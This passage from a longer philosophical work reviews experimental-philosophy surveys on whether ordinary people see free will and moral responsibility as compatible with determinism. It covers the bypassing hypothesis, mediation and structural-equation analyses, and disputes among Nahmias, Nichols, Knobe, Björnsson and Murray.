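Incompatibilists have often claimed that ordinary people share their view. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, challenged this claim by surveying people without philosophical training. In one story, a future supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on January 26, 2195, and he does. Of about 20 people who read this, 76 per cent said that Jeremy acted of his own free will and 83 per cent that he was responsible. Most people gave similar answers to versions in which he saved a child or went jogging. Across three stories and hundreds of people, between two-thirds and four-fifths said that people in a deterministic universe act freely and responsibly.

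Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different result in 2007. In their Universe A, the past completely causes everything that happens, so if John decides to have French fries, he had to decide that, given the past. Universe B is the same except that the past doesn't fix human decisions. Over 90 per cent of people thought that our world is more like B, and only 14 per cent said that anyone in A could be fully morally responsible. But another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them held him fully responsible. Each group had a little over 40 people.

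Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, suggested that people are worried by descriptions of decisions that leave out the mind, not by determinism itself. To test this, he invented the Ertans, who live on a planet like ours but with far more advanced science. One group of students read that Ertan neuroscientists have found that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause every Ertan decision, and that genes and environment completely cause those processes. Another group read that Ertan psychologists have found that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that genes and upbringing completely cause those mental states. Both stories are equally deterministic, but only 18 per cent (4 of 22) of those who read the first said that the Ertans act of their own free will, compared with 72 per cent (18 of 25) of those who read the second.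 The figures for deserving credit or blame were 19 and 77 per cent.

The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Its meaning is less certain. Perhaps readers of the second story assumed that the Ertans freely choose their thoughts, in which case they had not accepted determinism. The 18 per cent figure also covers only people who passed a comprehension check. About a third of those who read about neurons failed it, and three-quarters of them said the Ertans were free, often because they didn't believe brain chemistry could explain everything people do.

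People also worry less when they are told that the brain shapes behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that the brain completely causes it. In *What does “free will” mean?* (2025), most of 197 Americans attributed free will to a person whose brain function, genes, preferences or exposure to advertising had shaped her behaviour. Most denied it only when she had taken a drug that made her compliant.

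### Why determinism does not imply bypassing

The philosopher Carl Ginet compared a person in a deterministic world to a child in a fairground car that runs on a track. The car has a steering wheel, and a child who turns it the way the car is going anyway feels as though she is steering. Nahmias thinks incompatibilists get some of their intuitive support from pictures like this one, which don't describe determinism. The fairground car would follow the track however the child turned the wheel. In an ordinary car, turning the wheel differently would take the driver somewhere else, even if earlier causes fix how she will turn it.

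In an input-output system, a person's beliefs and desires are part of the state, and they are bypassed only if changing them would leave the output the same. This doesn't follow from there being only one possible output for each state and input, as the door-answering device shows. If the woman had believed the sky was clear, she would have left her umbrella at home.

Bypassing is also close to fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. A determinist says the woman will take the umbrella *given* the past and the laws, and the past includes her looking out of the window. Whether her belief or only her neurons caused her to take it is a separate question, which belongs to the exclusion argument.

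### Evidence that people infer bypassing

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, proposed that people who seem to be incompatibilists have mostly confused determinism with bypassing. About 250 people read either one of Nichols and Knobe's stories or one about a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and always unfolds the same way. They rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three were about free will, responsibility and blame, and four were about bypassing, for example that "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing".

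The more people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed (a correlation of −0.73). Murray and Nahmias then used a method called mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects another by way of a third. It had four steps:

1. Which abstract story people had read predicted how much freedom and responsibility they attributed.
2. It also predicted how far they agreed with the bypassing statements.
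3. Their answers about bypassing predicted their answers about freedom and responsibility.
4. Once the analysis took the bypassing answers into account, the story itself no longer predicted the answers about freedom and responsibility.

This is what we would expect if the stories made people think of bypassing, and bypassing made them deny freedom.

In a second study, Murray and Nahmias added a passage to the stories stating that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions. People then attributed more freedom, which fits the hypothesis. But 49 per cent of those who read the abstract story about Universe A still gave bypassing answers, saying that mental states have no effect, down from 66 per cent. Murray and Nahmias thought that the story might have seemed to contradict itself. Other researchers suspected that these people had not misread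 the story.

### Does the denial of free will come first?

Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, point out that mediation analysis assumes a direction of causation without testing it. If we know a road is wet, we can predict it has rained, but the wet road didn't cause the rain. Perhaps people first decide that nobody in Universe A has free will, and agree with the bypassing statements as a result. When Murray and Nahmias ran their analysis in this direction, it fitted too.

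Rose and Nichols therefore had 60 people read about both universes and answer questions about only one of them. They compared the two orders using structural equation models, which measure how well a causal explanation fits the data. The model in which denying freedom and responsibility leads to bypassing answers fitted well (*p* = 0.34, where a low value counts against the model), while the reverse model did not (*p* = 0.0013). Sixty people is a small sample for this purpose, but another experiment with 109 people favoured the same order even more clearly. Neither experiment directly changed people's opinions about free will to see whether their bypassing answers followed, so the evidence for this order is statistical fit, and some third factor could explain both answers.

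People apply bypassing selectively, which is a better reason to doubt that they simply misunderstand determinism. When Knobe asked people to imagine computers in a deterministic universe, they tended to reject the claim that the computers' programs and data have no effect on what the computers do. They also rejected the claim that people's emotions have no effect on their facial expressions. In another study, people said that volcanoes in such a universe still depend on the physical processes that come before them. Someone who had confused determinism with fatalism should have made the same mistake about volcanoes.

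Rose and Nichols explored this contrast with three stories, about a man who decides to have French fries, a man who adds 39 and 6 in his head, and an earthquake that knocks over a tree. After each story, they asked whether the relevant cause (what people think and want, the numbers they add, or the shaking) had any effect, and whether such events happen in that universe.

| Story | Agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | Say that such events happen there |
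|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 4.75 | 53% |
| Adding | 3.50 | 88% |
| Earthquake | 2.00 | 100% |

Nearly half of the participants denied that anyone in a deterministic universe makes decisions, and they were more likely than the others to say that thoughts and wants have no effect. Rose and Nichols conclude that many people think decisions are by nature undetermined. Such a person might accept the bypassing statement because they think a deterministic universe contains no decisions, just as a determinist would accept "Random processes have no effect on people's behaviour" because a deterministic universe contains no random processes.

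This would explain why people treat computers differently, but the evidence for it is mixed. Of the 158 participants, 63 failed a simple comprehension check and are left out of the table. In a follow-up with 103 people, the scenario described a man who either looked at a menu and said "French fries" or added up two prices and said "$6". Participants were less willing to say that he had made a decision (4.07 on a scale from 1 to 6) than that he had added the prices (4.69). But 4.07 is above the midpoint of 3.5, so on average they agreed that he had decided.

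An earlier survey by Nahmias also counts against the idea that most people regard choices as specially undetermined. He asked 99 students whether a lightning strike, a choice of ice cream and a decision to steal a necklace would happen again if the universe restarted from the same conditions. Thirty said yes to all three and 40 said no to all three. Only nine thought that the lightning would strike again but that the choices might go differently. (The question about the lightning asked whether *everything* would happen the same way, so some people may have had human choices in mind there as well.)

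### What "no effect" might mean

In *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, Björnsson offers a third explanation, that people understand determinism reasonably well but take "no effect" to mean "no independent effect". Which causes we mention depends on what we are trying to explain. Asked why a house burned down, we usually mention the lightning and take the oxygen for granted, but a fire engineer might mention the missing lightning rod. We normally explain an action by the agent's reasons, but a story that traces everything back to the beginning of the universe makes those reasons look like just some of the many causes. Someone who sees things this way will deny that the agent is responsible, and will also agree that her wants have "no effect", meaning that they add nothing that earlier events hadn't already determined.

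Björnsson tested this by asking 155 people about the bypassing statements and a more explicit statement. The explicit statement was that when earlier events cause someone's action, they typically do so by affecting what the person believes and wants, which in turn causes the action. People who think that beliefs and desires do nothing should reject it. But 122 of the 155 agreed with it, and those who agreed were slightly more likely to accept the bypassing statements (a correlation of 0.25). Agreement was also almost unrelated to how much responsibility people attributed. In the experiment with 109 people, the link between the explicit statement and the bypassing answers disappeared but didn't become negative.

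People may agree too easily with a long and reasonable-sounding sentence, so these results don't settle the matter. The explanation also has to account for why people don't think anything is missing in a deterministic computer, whose data have no independent effect on its output either. Björnsson's answer is that nobody expected the data to have such an effect. If he is right, people who already believe that our own world is deterministic should find Universe A less strange and be less inclined to see its inhabitants as bypassed. The survey results fit this prediction, although few of the respondents were determinists.

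*Freedom From What?* (2022) adds evidence against the original hypothesis. In one subgroup of participants, answers about whether desires and decisions cause actions explained little, if any, of determinism's effect on judgements of freedom and responsibility.

### Do people have a view about determinism at all?

Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, doubt that any of these surveys measures a settled opinion. (This is Samuel Murray, not Nahmias's co-author Dylan Murray.) They gave 556 people one of seven stories that earlier researchers had used, and tested for three errors:

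- Bypassing: it makes no sense to say that Jeremy made his own choice to rob the bank, or it wasn't up to him.
- Fatalism: he would have robbed it "no matter what he tried to do".
- Intrusion: he might have chosen not to rob it even if everything beforehand, including the laws of nature, had been the same.

The last error is called intrusion because people bring chance into a story that rules it out. Judged by their average answers, 69 per cent of people made the bypassing error, 82 per cent the fatalism error and 55 per cent the intrusion error. Only 16 of the 556 people avoided all three errors, and 190 made all three.

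The errors were associated with different ratings of free will. Among people who didn't bring in chance, those who avoided the bypassing error rated Jeremy's free will at 4.16 out of 7 on average, and those who made it rated it at 2.69. People who did bring in chance gave ratings of about 5.3 whether or not they made the bypassing error. So some of the apparent compatibilists in the early surveys may not have accepted determinism, and some of the apparent incompatibilists may have imagined something worse than determinism.

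The 69 per cent figure probably overstates how many people think that beliefs do nothing. Van Inwagen understands determinism, and he would still agree that robbing the bank wasn't up to Jeremy. Murray and colleagues reply that in earlier work people's answers to these items closely matched their answers to the statement that Jeremy's desires and beliefs have no effect on what he does. But Björnsson disputes the meaning of statements like that one. The fatalism result is harder to explain away, because what Jeremy tries to do is part of what causes the robbery.

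Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, takes the strange answers at face value. On this reading, people believe that ordinary human agency couldn't exist in a deterministic universe, although computers would work there as usual. They think that someone there could give in to a craving for ice cream but not resist it. Knobe argues that researchers who keep rewriting their stories until people give more sensible answers will only hide what people think.

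Samuel Murray objected in a comment that people's answers contradict one another. In his study, 36 per cent of participants agreed with both the bypassing items and the intrusion items, so they held that the choice wasn't Jeremy's to make and also that he could have chosen otherwise. Murray concluded that people have no concept of determinism until someone teaches them one. Knobe thinks people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Murray conceded that inconsistent answers alone don't show that a concept is missing, and neither had a decisive test.

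The answers depend heavily on the story. In Murray and colleagues' study, 85 per cent of those who read about Universe A made the bypassing error, compared with 54 per cent of those who read a story making clear that Jim could have acted differently only if something earlier had been different. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves designed that kind of story to bring out the implications of determinism, and in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* they found that people who read it mostly gave incompatibilist answers. But in Murray and colleagues' later study, which used somewhat different questions, people who read it leaned slightly towards saying that Jim had free will. In that study, 51 per cent allowed that people in Universe A could be responsible, compared with 14 per cent in the original Universe A study.

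### Dualists and physicalists

If people reject freedom in a deterministic world because they think of the mind as separate from the brain, their other beliefs about the mind should help predict whether they believe in free will. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* reports that, in several cultures, people's views on whether mind and body are distinct predicted their belief in free will better than their views on determinism did. Evidence of determinism in the brain might therefore do little to weaken belief in free will among people who think they are more than their brains.

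In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) found that physicalists at first seemed more inclined than dualists to say that determinism rules out free will. But physicalists were also more likely to misread determinism as epiphenomenalism. Once Carstensen corrected for this, the difference disappeared, and both groups still tended to think free will incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. Another of Carstensen's experiments, with 158 people, found the same pattern among those who understood the stories. This is hard to reconcile with Murray and colleagues' results, in which people who avoided both bypassing and intrusion were close to the middle of the scale.

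Physicalists make this mistake more often, though anyone who identifies beliefs with brain states has no reason to think that the brain bypasses them. Perhaps they take "everything has a prior cause" to mean that neurons alone cause behavior, which is how the argument from physical causes begins. The Ertan experiment suggests that talk of neurons has a similar effect on students.

### What surveys can settle

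These experiments help explain why the argument persuades people. Someone who hears that the brain is an input-output system may picture the fairground car, or may think that a settled decision is not a decision. Neither reaction shows that the argument is sound, just as the chance of tails after five heads in a row would still be one half even if most people expected tails.

Surveys can help show what people mean by "free will". If most people use the term for something that determinism rules out, a compatibilist who rejects step 2 is defending a different kind of freedom from theirs. The results so far are too unstable to establish that most people use it this way, and even a clear result would not affect step 3, the claim that beliefs need free will.

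Very few of the surveys asked directly whether beliefs would exist in a deterministic universe. In a follow-up, Björnsson asked 136 people whether people in Universe A or Universe B "believe things about their situation". The answers depended little on which universe the question was about (a correlation of 0.17). Although many people say that beliefs would have no effect in a deterministic world, determinism hardly seems to make them doubt that beliefs would exist.
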